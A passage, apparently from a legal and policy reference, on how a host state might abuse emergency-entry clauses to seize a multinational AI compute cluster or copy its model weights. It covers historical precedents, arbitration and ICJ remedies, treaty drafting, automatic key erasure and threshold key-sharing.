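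Police had to stop examining the crime scene at 11:30 the next morning, little more than two hours after the plane had left, even though they had three killings to investigate. The Interior Ministry's magazine suggests that this was because OPEC did not want an investigation, as some of its members had been involved in the attack, and Austria feared that OPEC might move elsewhere. Austria's restraint was partly self-interest, and the host of an AI cluster might not have the same interest in keeping its guests happy.

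### Seizures that needed no emergency

One host's good conduct is little evidence of how often other hosts abuse emergency clauses. Even a long record without complaints would be weak evidence, because an organization cannot protest a theft it has not noticed. If it does notice, it may keep quiet to stay on good terms with the government whose police protect it. Few organizations have owned anything worth faking an emergency to take, so past good conduct may only reflect a lack of temptation.

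Authorities that have openly taken over an organization's premises have not needed an emergency as a pretext. In April 2022, Nicaragua announced that it was expelling the Organization of American States (OAS), a regional body that had criticized the country's elections. Nicaragua's stated grounds were political, and it did not claim that anybody was in danger. Police occupied the organization's office in Managua, and the government then expropriated the building. The OAS protested that its premises were inviolable, but it did not get the office back.

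In Yemen, the Houthi movement controls the capital, Sanaa, although most countries do not recognize it as the government. In August 2024, Houthi officials made staff at the UN human rights office hand over documents, furniture, vehicles and the keys to the premises. Houthi forces raided other UN offices in 2025. That October, they entered a UN compound in Sanaa, held the staff and took telephones, computers and servers. The Houthis accused UN employees of spying.

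A government that has decided to seize a cluster and accept the consequences can do the same. Deleting the emergency clause from its headquarters agreement would not stop it, because it would send in the police anyway and give a different reason. But Nicaragua was already leaving the OAS, and the Houthis had few allies to lose. The host of a shared cluster would probably have allies, foreign investors and a chip supplier it wanted to keep, so a pretext would be more useful to it.

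### What a pretext would still buy

If soldiers appear at the fence, the staff know what is happening and can lock the doors, revoke credentials and erase the keys to the weights. If a fire alarm sounds, they do almost the opposite, opening the gate, unlocking the exits, shutting down the machines and leaving. A host that uses a fire as a pretext gains time, because nobody is resisting yet, and gets rid of witnesses. In Moscow in 1991, smoke drove out the escorts. Few duty officers would or should do what the CIA's station chief did in 1977, when he disobeyed the ambassador's order to leave so that he could guard his files, and sat beside them with a revolver.

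The host also gains from confusion. In the first hours, the other nine owners would know only that there had been a fire, and some of their ministers would be asleep. The owners might spend the first day arranging a meeting, and better information might take weeks. A month after the 1991 embassy fire, a White House official said that nobody could "really pinpoint exactly what happened", even though the embassy had security officers, an armed guard and a powerful government to investigate the loss.

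A pretext makes a host's own officials more likely to obey an order to enter. Houston's firefighters waited outside because their department understood the rule, and Kreisky's government considered OPEC's legal status even while attackers were threatening to kill hostages. Officials like these might refuse to raid a treaty-protected site, but they would respond to a reported fire without question. The host can then send in a small second team that knows the real purpose, while everyone else believes the emergency is real. This also gives the organization some protection, because a fire commander who finds no fire, or who sees strangers far from where it was reported, could later contradict the government's account.

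Foreign governments may also hesitate. In 1991 the United States had to complain of theft and thank firefighters for their bravery in the same statement. The owners of a cluster would find it similarly awkward to impose sanctions on a country whose fire service had just saved their building. A chip maker might keep supplying parts until someone proved the host had acted in bad faith. This hesitation probably wouldn't last through an occupation of several weeks, but the host may need only a few days to establish itself in the building and offer the other owners a deal.

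Using an emergency as a pretext has disadvantages for the host. By invoking an emergency clause, the host accepts that the premises are inviolable and that its officials must leave when the danger is over. If they stay longer, the host's own justification for entering counts against it. A claim of national security has no such time limit. A fake emergency also requires a fire, or at least a convincing alarm, and investigators can often tell when someone set a fire deliberately.

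### Signs of rescue and signs of takeover

Most fire alarms are ordinary, so one suspicious detail usually doesn't make a pretext likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one alarm in a thousand at the example cluster is a pretext, and that a certain suspicious detail is ten times as likely to appear in a pretext as in a rescue. Seeing that detail raises the chance of a pretext to about one in a hundred. Three such details raise it to about one in two, provided they are independent. If the host is already quarrelling openly with the other owners, one in ten may be a fairer starting point, and a single detail would then raise the chance to about one in two.

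Uniforms are weak evidence. Brown noticed that the suspect firemen in 1977 were wearing new ones, but the specialists needed for a lithium battery fire may well have new equipment too. Whether the fire commander can identify everyone is a more useful test. Rescuers need hoses, breathing equipment and thermal cameras, but have no obvious use for empty drives or tools for opening servers. The items they remove are also evidence. South Korean firefighters carried burnt batteries out of the Daejeon data centre because they were a fire hazard, a reason that does not apply to computer disks from an undamaged office, like those in Moscow.

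A host that has the duty officer's number and does not call it looks suspicious. Austria set a good example when it could not reach OPEC's Secretary General and turned to the member states. But asking proves little by itself, since the Soviet fire officer in 1977 asked Toon repeatedly. Toon's deputy was reporting that fire by telephone from inside the embassy when the line went dead mid-sentence, so a failed line is not strong evidence either.

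How officials react to better information about a fire is a stronger sign of their intent than where they first want to go, because firefighters can go to the wrong room by mistake. During the 1977 fire, the Soviet commander wanted to return to the tenth floor, which held sensitive equipment, because he thought a new fire had started there. American officers had found that it was in the generator room on the ninth. Sandy Gust, an embassy employee, explained this to him and persuaded him to use foam instead of water. If the commander had been looking for secrets, he would have had reason to insist on the tenth floor.

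Preparation is another strong sign of a pretext, because a real fire surprises the host too. A fast response is normal, since fire services keep plans and special equipment ready. It is much harder to explain a taxi waiting round the corner, or technicians who arrive at dawn with replacement software for machines that nobody has reported damaged.

Whether officials leave is the best test for a takeover, but a poor one for theft, because a thief wants to leave. The three suspected KGB men in 1991 left before the fire was over and avoided the checkpoint on the way out. A better test for theft is whether people leave by the route where the organization's staff can see and count them.

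### Two alarms at the example cluster

In both versions of this invented incident, a battery in hall two really catches fire on a Saturday night, and the alarm automatically calls the fire brigade. The most valuable weights are on storage servers in hall one.

| Time | Rescue | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2:22 | Twelve firefighters arrive and ask for the duty officer | The same twelve arrive, followed by eight people in protective suits whom their commander does not know |
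| 2:25 | A network link fails; its cable runs through hall two | Every outside line fails, including cables that run nowhere near hall two |
| 2:40 | The commander wants to check hall one, sees normal temperature readings and sends one firefighter with the duty officer | The eight go to hall one, ignore the readings and order all staff outside the fence |
| 4:00 | The fire is out, and the crew moves burnt batteries into the yard | The fire is out, and the crew moves burnt batteries into the yard, but the eight stay in hall one |
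| 9:00 | Two firefighters are still watching the batteries with the duty officer | The fire brigade has gone, police control the gate, and a lorry brings technicians and new drives |

The twelve firefighters behave equally well in both versions, so the duty officer should let them into hall two either way. Refusing them because of the eight strangers would repeat the mistake made in Montreal. The duty officer can admit the firefighters and still object to the second team, and the fire commander may even agree with the objection.

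At 2:25 the rescue looks slightly suspicious too, because a network link is down. In the takeover every line is down, which is more worrying, but a power fault might explain it. The evidence is much stronger at 2:40, when the eight ignore readings that show no danger in hall one and remove the only people who could watch what they do. One group following one plan would do both, so the duty officer should not treat these as independent evidence, but an innocent explanation is still hard to find. By nine o'clock the technicians and new drives leave little doubt, but by then the other owners can do much less about it.

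If the host wanted only a copy of a model, the eight unidentified people could leave with the fire engines at four, and there would be no police at the gate and no lorry. The duty officer would know only that the lines had failed and that the eight had spent more than an hour alone in hall one. The host could say that they had been looking for smoke.

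## Contesting an entry

An organization cannot force the host to hand back any material that people copied while unsupervised on its premises during an emergency entry. It can start contesting the entry while they are still inside, and the first steps do not depend on any treaty provision.

### Objecting on the spot

The duty officer should first ask the officials to leave or, if a fire is still burning, ask only those who are not fighting it. Even if nobody obeys, a request from an officer with authority to make it ends presumed consent, on the better reading of most emergency clauses, and the host then needs another ground for staying. The request should be narrow enough that the host cannot later call it obstruction. For example, telling the commander that hall two is open but nobody may be in hall one is better than ordering everybody out.

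The organization should then record who entered, which rooms they used, what they carried and what the temperature sensors showed. It should send a copy to another member state, because the host may control the site within hours.

The head of the organization then protests in writing to the foreign ministry. This stops the host from treating silence as consent and helps to establish a dispute, which an arbitration clause normally requires. In *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate* (1988), an opinion about the Palestine Liberation Organization's office in New York, the International Court of Justice found a dispute even though the United States had never argued that its conduct was lawful. The Court also held that a dispute can exist before a host carries out the contested decision. If the host's parliament passed a law letting inspectors into the cluster without consent, the organization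 could therefore start the procedure at once.

### Arbitration under Section 21

Under Section 21 of the UN's agreement with the United States, the two sides must first try to settle a dispute by negotiation or another agreed method. If they fail, three arbitrators give a final decision. The Secretary-General names one, the US Secretary of State names another, and those two choose the third. If they cannot agree, the President of the International Court of Justice chooses.

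During the arbitration, either side may ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the Court on a legal question. Until the opinion arrives, both sides must observe any interim decision by the arbitrators, who then make a final decision that takes the opinion into account. In a dispute over entry, an interim decision could require the police to leave the premises or forbid the host to use anything its officials had copied. But the arbitrators must be appointed first, and Section 21 provides no remedy if one side refuses to appoint its arbitrator.

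In 1988 the United States refused to arbitrate a dispute over the PLO's office in New York. The PLO had observer status at the UN, and its office was on East 65th Street, outside the headquarters district. In December 1987 Congress passed a law aimed at closing it. The Secretary-General invoked Section 21 of the Headquarters Agreement on 14 January and named an arbitrator by 11 February, but the United States named nobody. On 2 March the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the United States had to arbitrate. Nine days later the United States replied that it would close the office "irrespective of any obligations" under the agreement, and that arbitration would serve no useful purpose. An American official said the government would not take part in proceedings before arbitrators or the Court, though it sent the Court a written statement two weeks later.

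On 26 April, 55 days after the request, the International Court of Justice unanimously concluded that the United States had to arbitrate. The UN did not need to go through American courts first, and the United States could not rely on its own law to escape a treaty. About five weeks of talks satisfied the requirement to negotiate before arbitration, even though the United States did not regard them as formal negotiations, because talks can be very short if they reach a deadlock. A host therefore cannot avoid arbitration simply by prolonging talks.

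No arbitration followed. The United States had meanwhile sued the PLO in a federal court in New York and promised to leave the office open until the court ruled. In June the judge held that the law did not apply to the mission, which was the outcome the UN wanted, and the government did not appeal.

If the United States had kept refusing, the UN might have been unable to proceed. In 1950 the Court considered a similar arrangement in the peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. It held that the Secretary-General could not appoint the third member of a commission while one side refused to name its own member.

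### Advisory opinions

Advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice are not normally binding, but section 30 of the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges requires the UN and a member state to accept the Court's opinion as "decisive" in a dispute between them. The host cannot block a request for an opinion by refusing to name an arbitrator. But the Secretary-General cannot make the request alone, so a UN organ with the power to ask must vote for it. The Court can also answer only legal questions, such as what inviolability means. Arbitrators would be better placed to decide factual questions, such as whether there was smoke in hall one.

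The World Health Organization used the ordinary advisory procedure in 1980, when some members wanted to move its regional office out of Alexandria and others argued that its agreement with Egypt required up to a year of talks and then two years' notice. The World Health Assembly voted on 20 May to ask the Court for an opinion, and the Court gave one seven months later, on 20 December.

In *Interpretation of the Agreement of 25 March 1951* (1980), the International Court of Justice widened the question to the general rules for relocating an international organization's office. It found that an organization and its host owe each other cooperation and good faith, including a duty to consult. It also rejected the idea that an organization has absolute power over where it is located, since nothing makes it a "super-State".

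Either side could cite this opinion in a dispute over entry, because a host fails to cooperate if it enters and then refuses to explain why, and so does an organization that will not discuss a real fire hazard. The duty to consult gives the organization a legal ground for demanding the host's evidence promptly, but it does not settle who was right about the emergency.

### What a new organization would lack

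A new organization of ten states could not rely on Section 21 or Section 30, because those provisions cover the UN. According to UIA's *International Associations Statutes Series* (1988), governments often use the UN's conventions on privileges as models for new organizations, but smaller organizations have to work out a headquarters agreement with their host. If that agreement has no arbitration clause, the host can decline to arbitrate.

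The organization could not sue the host at the International Court of Justice either, because only states can be parties to cases there. A headquarters agreement that made the Court's advisory opinions "decisive" would not solve this, since only bodies authorized under the UN Charter may request them. The WHO relied on the Charter, its own constitution and its agreement with the UN for its authority to ask. A new organization would need similar authority or would have to persuade the General Assembly to ask on its behalf.

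The nine other owners are states, so they could sue if the host had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. But they are not parties to the headquarters agreement, which is between the organization and the host. They would be safer relying on the founding treaty, if it contains both a promise not to interfere with the cluster and a clause sending disputes to the Court. Otherwise they can only protest, negotiate, apply political pressure and perhaps turn to the host's own courts.

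### The 2025 opinion and exceptions to inviolability

The International Court of Justice (2025) addressed inviolability again on 22 October 2025, in an opinion on Israel's obligations toward the UN in the occupied Palestinian territory. The General Assembly had voted to request the opinion on 19 December 2024, according to the Court's summary, *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025).

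Two participants argued that security concerns could justify limits on the UN's immunities. The Court answered that states must raise alleged abuses within the existing legal framework and must not disregard their Charter obligations "based solely" on their own "unilateral assessment". It also held that inviolability continues during armed conflict. If the UN determines that a building is still its premises, states may set that view aside only for "the most compelling reasons". The Court added that military damage to UN premises "may amount to a violation", which left open whether all such damage does.

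Mageste Castelar Campos (2026), in *The inviolability of the United Nations in armed conflicts*, reports Milanovic's suggestion that "may" could imply an exception where the laws of war permit the damage, but prefers to think the Court was leaving room for justifications that the rules on inviolability already recognize, such as consent. Kunyang Li, in Völkerrechtsblog's *The UN in the Line of Fire* (2026), criticizes the Court for being tentative when most states' written submissions had treated inviolability as absolute in wartime, and for never defining "the most compelling reasons". Shany and Cohen, writing in Lawfare, accept the Court's conclusion but question its broader remarks on the protections due to the UN's agency for Palestinian refugees.

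Mageste Castelar Campos's reading seems the best of these, because the Court never mentioned military necessity in this passage. The reading also fits emergency clauses easily, since a host that has such a clause and enters within its terms has consent. The word "may" does little to help a host without a clause, which would still have to prove necessity or some other recognized excuse.

Li also points out that armed forces can hardly ask the UN for consent before every strike. He proposes a UN office or special rapporteur to advise the Secretary-General quickly on whether a waiver is needed. Fire brigades have much the same problem, but presumed consent lets them enter without asking first.

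The opinion is weaker authority for an organization outside the UN because the Court reasoned from the UN's functions, which often take it into areas of conflict. Mageste Castelar Campos asks whether that reasoning would protect even the WHO in wartime. An organization that trains AI models is further removed from work in areas of conflict than the WHO is.

### Proving what only the host saw

International courts generally expect each side to prove the facts it relies on. The organization would have to show that officials entered without express consent, which is usually easy. The host would then rely on the emergency clause, so it should have to prove that the clause's conditions were met. Depending on the wording, the host might have to prove an actual emergency, reasonable cause to believe in one, or an attempt to reach the head of the organization.

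Suppose the host's intelligence service reports that a model at the cluster is about to attack a hospital's computers. Officials enter the premises, and the host refuses to show anyone the report. Dikker Hupkes's presumption in favour of the host's judgment works badly here, because the organization cannot rebut a report it has never seen. A tribunal could offer to read the report in private or have an independent expert examine it. If the host still refused to disclose it, the tribunal should treat the emergency as unproved.

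Some authority supports this. The United States had justified its attacks on Iranian oil platforms as self-defence. In 2003 the Court required it to prove that Iran had attacked first, and found the evidence insufficient. The 2025 warning about unilateral assessments also lends some support, although it concerned alleged abuses of UN privileges rather than emergencies.

An organization that claims officials copied a model must prove it. The Corfu Channel case of 1949 may help. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and Britain could not get direct evidence of what Albania knew. The Court did not shift the burden of proof to Albania, but it let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. An organization whose staff the police had ordered outside the fence could ask for the same treatment. A log showing that a server sent out two terabytes while only officials were in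 the hall would be strong evidence. The organization could refuse to disclose its logs because its archives are inviolable, but that would make a tribunal suspicious of what they contained.

The organization only needs to show that the officials entered outside the terms of the clause or, once inside, did something the agreement forbids. It does not need to prove that the fire was a pretext. Courts usually want stronger evidence for an accusation of bad faith, so the narrower claim is easier to win.

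### Reparation for copied weights

In 1928 the Court's predecessor held that reparation must, as far as possible, wipe out all the consequences of an unlawful act. For seized chips, this means returning them and paying for lost use and damage. Copied weights are harder to remedy, because the organization still has the original and the harm comes from the host having a copy. Full restitution would require the host to delete every copy, along with any models it had built from them, and to let inspectors check, though inspectors could not prove that no copy remained.

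Compensation requires a value for the model. The example cluster's chips cost about three billion dollars, so if training costs a tenth as much as the cluster, the model cost at least 300 million dollars to train. That figure roughly measures what the host saved, but not what the other owners lost. The fee they would have charged for a private copy might be a better measure. The host would reply that it could use the model anyway as one of the owners, and the others would answer that it could do so only on terms they had all agreed. The founding treaty should settle that argument. If the host used the model against another owner, however, there is no market price for the harm.

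The Court ordered a more practical remedy in a dispute between Timor-Leste and Australia. In December 2013 Australian agents seized documents and electronic data from the Canberra office of a lawyer advising Timor-Leste, which went to the Court two weeks later. On 3 March 2014 the Court ordered Australia to keep the material and any copies under seal, and to ensure that nobody used the contents to Timor-Leste's disadvantage while the case continued. Australia returned the material in 2015. A similar order about model weights would make it risky for the host to sell access to the model or give it to its companies, but it would do little to prevent secret use.

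### How long the procedures take

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Chips shut down after their cooling fails | Minutes |
| Copying a two-terabyte model at one gigabyte a second | About half an hour |
| PLO opinion, from request to answer | 55 days |
| Order on Timor-Leste's data, from application | 76 days |
| WHO opinion, from vote to answer | 7 months |
| 2025 opinion, from vote to answer | 10 months |

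None of these procedures could stop a theft in progress. Even the fastest took nearly eight weeks, and the resulting opinion established only that arbitration was required.

An occupation leaves more time to contest the entry, because the host cannot use the machines at once. If the arbitrators were already appointed, an interim decision within two or three weeks could come before the host had made much use of the chips. The decision would not remove the police from the gate, but it would make it harder for the host to keep calling the occupation a rescue.

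Some hosts will ignore a ruling. Israel's foreign ministry said that it "categorically rejects" the 2025 opinion, according to UN News' *Israel is obliged to let aid flow into Occupied Palestinian Territory* (2025). But a finding that the host broke the agreement still gives a reason to act to governments and chip suppliers that held back while the facts were in dispute. Even a late ruling can settle what the clause means before the next emergency.

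## Writing the clause and planning for its use

The nine owners who will not host the example cluster have the most bargaining power before the chips arrive, while another country might still offer a site. They can use that power to negotiate the emergency clause and to settle who answers the telephone, who holds the keys to the weights, and what the machines do when outsiders enter a hall.

### Four ways to provide for emergencies

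The owners could leave out an emergency clause, as the UN did in New York and the IAEA did in Vienna. This suits a site with a duty officer better than it suits most offices, because somebody can consent at any hour. It works badly if the duty officer has been overcome by smoke. The crew could then justify entry only by pleading necessity, and a cautious commander might wait outside. The owners would also lose the chance to set conditions, because a host that relies on necessity has not agreed to any list of services or rule about equipment.

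A drafter who wants no emergency exception must also check that another provision does not create one. The UN Juridical Yearbook (1968) prints Britain's agreement with the shipping body that later became the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Article 6(3) requires the Secretary-General's express consent to entry, with no provision for presuming it. But under Article 6(5), nothing in the agreement prevents the reasonable application of measures to protect the premises against fire. Britain could read that sentence as allowing the fire brigade to enter during a fire without contacting anyone first.

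A clause can also be very narrow. *The International Criminal Police Organisation (Immunities and Privileges) Order 2023*, British legislation for Interpol, covers only "an uncontrolled fire or other similar disaster" that immediately threatens public safety and requires prompt protective action. The order's part on *Immunities, privileges, reliefs and exemptions of the Organisation* also limits the purpose of entry to removing that threat. At the example cluster, this wording would exclude a battery fire that the sprinklers were containing, and probably one that endangered only machines. If a crew entered because smoke threatened the town and the wind then carried the smoke away, they might have to stop while the hall was still burning, unless the duty officer asked them to stay.

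That is tolerable where a duty officer can nearly always ask. It also seems negotiable. In the *UK European Forest Institute Host Country Agreement* (2024), Britain accepted the much wider wording "fire or other emergencies requiring prompt protective action".

The owners could instead copy the Seibersdorf rule, in IAEA's *The Text of an Agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1990), and admit the host only when the organization cannot control an incident. This leaves the judgement to the people with the best information. But in a battery fire, the staff may not realize they have failed until the fire has spread to the next cabinet. The rule makes most sense for a site with its own fire brigade, whose commander can recognize early that the brigade needs help.

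The remaining option is to agree on rules of entry in advance. The UK Government's *Headquarters Agreement* (1991) with the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development lets officials assume consent in a fire or another disaster that requires prompt protective action. It also requires the bank and the government to agree "under what circumstances and in what manner" officials may enter without prior consent for fire prevention, sanitary regulations or emergencies. On the best reading, officials can enter at once in a disaster, but in lesser emergencies they cannot enter without consent until the rules are agreed.

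Such rules can contain details that would look odd in a treaty, such as telephone numbers, which gate to use and the radio channel, and the two sides can update them easily. But if they never write the rules, the host has no right to enter in a lesser emergency and the fire crew has no instructions. The IMO's 1968 agreement has no comparable duty. BIS's *Host Country Agreement between the Bank for International Settlements*, which covers the London office of a bank owned by central banks, has a weaker version that provides for administrative arrangements "where necessary", perhaps in a memorandum.

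The government's first draft of the order needed to put the EBRD rule into British law left the rule out, according to Hansard (1991), the record of parliamentary debates. A committee that checks the drafting of such orders objected, and the Foreign Office replaced the draft with one that included the rule. The Foreign Office deliberately left out a separate duty to admit utility workers. The minister, Mark Lennox-Boyd, explained that the bank's representatives would accept this duty under international law but did not want it in British law. Fire crews usually follow the law of their own country, so the owners of a cluster should check that the host's legislation repeats the limits they negotiated.

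A narrow clause, with detailed rules agreed before the site opens, seems best for the example cluster. The duty officer can consent to entry in any situation the clause does not cover.

### Conditions of entry and their cost in a fire

A duty to call the organization first causes almost no delay if the dispatcher calls while the fire engine is on the road. It causes more delay if a crew is already at the gate, so any waiting period must be short. Existing texts are vague about this. Scottish legislation for CERN, headed *European Organization for Nuclear Research*, presumes consent in a fire if it is "not practicable to contact the Director-General". A protocol published by the UK Government is looser. It applies where *seeking* consent is not practicable, so a host could argue that its officers were too busy to telephone. A clause for a cluster could give one telephone number and a waiting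 time of two minutes.

Limiting entry to named services keeps out the police, the intelligence services and the ministry. Organizations already give hosts similar lists. An article that Dikker Hupkes quotes required the Yugoslavia tribunal to give the Netherlands the name of every official who could carry a gun on its premises, with the weapon's serial number. A list of individual firefighters, however, would be out of date at the next change of shift, and in a long fire the host may need crews from other towns. It would be quicker to list whole services, including neighbouring ones, and have the commander vouch for each person. A host could still enrol its agents in the fire service.

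Escorting a fire crew takes staff that an organization may not have on duty. ECMWF, the European weather centre, limited its own staff at its Bologna data centre to 20 when it approved the facility (ECMWF 2017). Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people, so a staff of 20 means four on duty at once. In a fire, those four would also have to shut down equipment and account for their colleagues, so they could not follow twelve firefighters working in pairs. Escorts also need breathing equipment, with enough spare air to outlast the half hour that the Marines managed in Moscow. The fire grows while the crew waits for an escort. The organization should therefore have a right to send escorts, but the crew should be free to start without them.

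A strict time limit could force a crew out in the middle of a long battery fire like the one in Daejeon. The limit should therefore apply to presumed consent rather than to the crew's presence. After two hours, someone with authority is usually awake and able to decide whether the firefighters should stay. If not, the crew need only make another telephone call.

The duty to leave on request is risky when the duty officer wrongly sends the crew away, because lithium batteries can reignite after the crew has gone. Careless wording can also reverse the duty. In the BIS agreement, it applies to anyone who entered "without the presumed permission" of the bank's representatives. The drafters almost certainly meant "with", because the literal wording requires trespassers to leave when asked but not firefighters who relied on the presumption.

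Fire can travel through ducts and under floors, so firefighters need to look for it wherever it may have gone. A ban on touching equipment outside the hazard area delays that search by minutes when smoke spreads. Firefighters can do much of the search with a thermal camera, and a technician can open any racks they want to see inside. The ban should therefore cover opening and moving machines but allow firefighters to walk past them.

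If the site's own systems send the notice to all member states, it does not delay the firefighters. However, ministries will stop reading the messages if there is a false alarm every month. A host could also block the notice by cutting the site's communication lines before entering. To guard against this, the site could send a signal abroad every minute, so that the other member states treat silence as an alarm, but then every broken cable would raise one.

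A review held within days of the fire does not delay the firefighting. It has to happen quickly because systems overwrite their logs and cleaners throw out burnt equipment. Its main drawback is that a commander who expects foreign inspectors to examine every decision may hesitate to enter. The review should therefore cover only whether the host complied with the clause, and leave any mistakes in firefighting to the fire service. The host should not be able to block the review by refusing to name a reviewer. Chambre des Députés' *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017), the data embassy treaty, solves the same problem for arbitration by letting the President of the International Court of Justice appoint a missing arbitrator.

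### People who make the clause work

An on-site fire brigade, like the one at CERN, reduces the need for outsiders to enter. Keeping a crew of six on duty around the clock would take thirty firefighters, at five per post. At 100,000 dollars each, the brigade would cost three million dollars a year, about a thousandth of the price of the chips. Six people can put out a small fire or contain a larger one, but they could not fight a fire like Daejeon's without help. They would also need to train with the city brigade because they would see few real fires.

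The duty officer needs written authority to consent, and the host needs to know who has it. The IMO's 1968 agreement defines the Secretary-General to include the deputy in the Secretary-General's absence, and then any other official specially designated to act. Under the BIS agreement, permission can come from a representative whose name the bank has given to the Foreign Office. Together, these provisions would ensure that someone could always give or refuse consent for the organization. But a tired officer alone at night is easy to pressure, so the duty officer's authority should cover only fire and ambulance crews, and anyone else should need the Director General's consent. The duty officer should preferably not be a citizen of the host, which has more ways to pressure its own nationals.

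Dikker Hupkes recommends that hosts and organizations agree on assistance protocols and keep a database of contacts before an emergency. Joint drills show whether these work, for instance whether someone still answers the listed phone numbers. The EBRD's agreement usefully requires the government, if the bank asks, to work with it and the head of London's police on procedures to keep intruders out.

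Drills reveal the site's layout to the host, which reduces secrecy, but firefighters who do not know the layout can get lost in smoke and die. Drills also help staff and fire crews get to know one another, which makes strangers easier to notice.

Resident inspectors from several states would be witnesses whom the host does not employ. Keeping two on duty at all times would take about ten people. The American nuclear regulator stations inspectors permanently at power plants, where they can look at anything on any day, but they can still miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid over a period of years while inspectors were stationed there. Inspectors at a cluster could also steal a model for their own governments, and smoke would force them to leave with everyone else.

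### Automatic shutdown

The owners could set a hall to shut down if anyone enters without a valid badge. The machines would stop work and erase the keys needed to read the weights, leaving only encrypted copies on the drives. This method is well established on a small scale, as banks keep their keys in hardware modules that erase them when somebody opens the case. Nobody has comparable experience with a hall of 33,000 chips.

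Erasing the keys matters more than cutting the power. In 2008 a Princeton-led team showed that ordinary memory chips keep their contents for seconds or minutes after losing power, and for much longer if chilled. A prepared intruder could use that time to recover the keys. Encryption inside the processor helps, but it offers limited protection against someone with physical access to the machine. In 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors by placing a device that cost under $1,000 between the processor and its memory.

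Shutdowns can also cause harm. If the owners spread the three billion dollars for the chips over four years, an idle hour costs about 86,000 dollars, so a false alarm that stops the cluster for six hours costs about half a million. Dropping 150 megawatts at once can also disturb the power grid. In July 2024, a power line fault in Virginia was followed by a sudden loss of about 1,500 megawatts of demand, mostly from data centres, and grid operators had to bring the voltage back down. A host or a disgruntled employee could trigger the shutdown deliberately to stop a training run. People outside, for example in a hospital, may also depend on the models.

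Some equipment must therefore stay on, including the lights, fire detectors and cooling pumps. The shutdown system must never lock a door that people need to escape. It should also respond to any entry without a badge, whether or not the entry is lawful. If someone first had to decide that an entry was "unauthorized", the system would fail against a host with a plausible legal argument.

### Dividing the keys

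Once the working keys have gone, somebody has to be able to restart the cluster. The owners can divide a master key so that, for example, any six of the ten states can rebuild it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Treat the key as a number *s* and choose random numbers for the other coefficients of a polynomial:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

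The first state receives *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on up to *f*(10). Six points determine a polynomial of this degree, so any six states can calculate *s* = *f*(0). Five states learn nothing about *s*, because for every possible value of *s* exactly one such polynomial fits their five points. The calculation uses arithmetic in a finite field, in which every value is equally likely. The host would need help from five other states.

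The mathematics is proven, so failures come from people and equipment. If each state has a 90 percent chance of answering within an hour, independently of the others, the chance that at least six of the ten will answer in time is more than 99 percent. If the rule required all ten, the chance would be 35 percent. But the states are not independent if one problem can delay many of them at once, such as a fire that burns through the site's only working cable or an emergency that falls on Saturday night for most of them. Equipment can also fail. In February 2020, the small group of volunteers who must meet to unlock the master key of the internet's domain name system had to postpone a meeting for a few days because a safe would not open. If five of the ten states lost their shares or left the organization, the other five could never rebuild the key.

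Divided keys protect a model only while it is not running. A running model's weights must be readable in the chips' memory, so an intruder at a live machine does not need the master key. Automatic shutdown is therefore also needed to keep officials from finding the weights readable. The shutdown in turn relies on divided keys, because the host may otherwise be able to restart the model. Neither measure stops the host from erasing everything and running its own software on the chips.

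### A model clause

The clause below is this reference's own and comes from no treaty. "Duty officer" includes a deputy.

> 1. No official of the host state may enter the premises without the Director General's express consent, except under this article.
>
> 2. A fire or ambulance service listed in the annex may presume that consent if its commander has reasonable cause to believe that there is a fire on the premises, or another physical danger there that immediately threatens human life, and if the service has called the duty officer and received no answer for two minutes. If the duty officer refuses, the service may presume consent only to save human life from immediate danger.
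>
> 3. Anyone who enters because of an emergency, with express or presumed consent, may do only what is necessary to save life and end the danger. They may open or move computing equipment only if it is burning or blocks a rescue. They may not connect anything to it, copy data or take equipment off the premises.
>
> 4. The duty officer may send an escort, but the service need not wait for one.
>
> 5. Presumed consent ends when the danger ends, when the duty officer asks the service to leave, or after two hours, whichever comes first. Rescuers may finish bringing people to safety.
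>
> 6. The organization shall notify all member states of an entry at once. Inspectors from three member states other than the host shall have access to the site and to the host's records of the incident within three days, and shall report within ten.

Paragraph 1 would be almost useless if the agreement also had a national security clause like the one in the BIS agreement, which preserves Britain's right to apply "all appropriate safeguards". Britain must contact the bank immediately if it considers such a safeguard necessary, but it does not need the bank's consent. The owners of a cluster should refuse such a clause.

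In paragraph 2, "its commander" requires the belief to be the commander's, not a minister's. "Reasonable cause" covers reasonable mistakes, and "physical danger" excludes cyberattacks and misbehaving models, which the host can usually stop from outside. "There" refers to the source of the danger, so the paragraph covers poisonous smoke drifting into a town. It doesn't cover a burst pipe that threatens only machines, so the duty officer has to decide whether to ask for help.

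The sentence about refusal lets the host enter when people are in danger even if the duty officer refuses, which many clauses do not allow. The host would probably plead necessity and enter anyway, so permitting the entry makes the limits in paragraph 3 apply to it. However, a dishonest host can use the sentence to gain entry by claiming that somebody is trapped.

The list deliberately omits the police, so if attackers took the duty officer hostage, as happened to OPEC's Secretary General, the police could enter only with the Director General's consent or by relying on the plea of necessity. Owners who find that unacceptable could list one police unit for armed attacks only.

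Paragraph 3 covers entries with express consent because most entries at the example cluster will have it, and a duty officer admitting a crew at the gate has no time to dictate conditions. A crew may still carry a burning rack into the yard despite the ban on taking equipment away. Under paragraph 5, a crew that must leave can presume consent again if the conditions of paragraph 2 are met again. After a request to leave, those conditions require that somebody's life be in danger.

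The annex should contain the list of services, the telephone numbers, a map and the drill programme. The two sides should have to finish it before the first chips arrive, so that they are not left with only a promise to agree later.

### A battery fire under two clauses

The broad clause here, included for comparison, follows Article 6(4) of ECMWF's *Agreement between the Government of the Federal Republic of Germany* (2024), which covers an office in Bonn. It presumes consent to any necessary access if there is a "fire or other accident requiring immediate safety measures", or if the authorities have reasonable cause to believe that one has occurred or is about to. The authorities do not have to call anyone first. "Accident" is a little narrower than "emergency" because it does not naturally cover a deliberate attack, though it clearly covers a battery fire.

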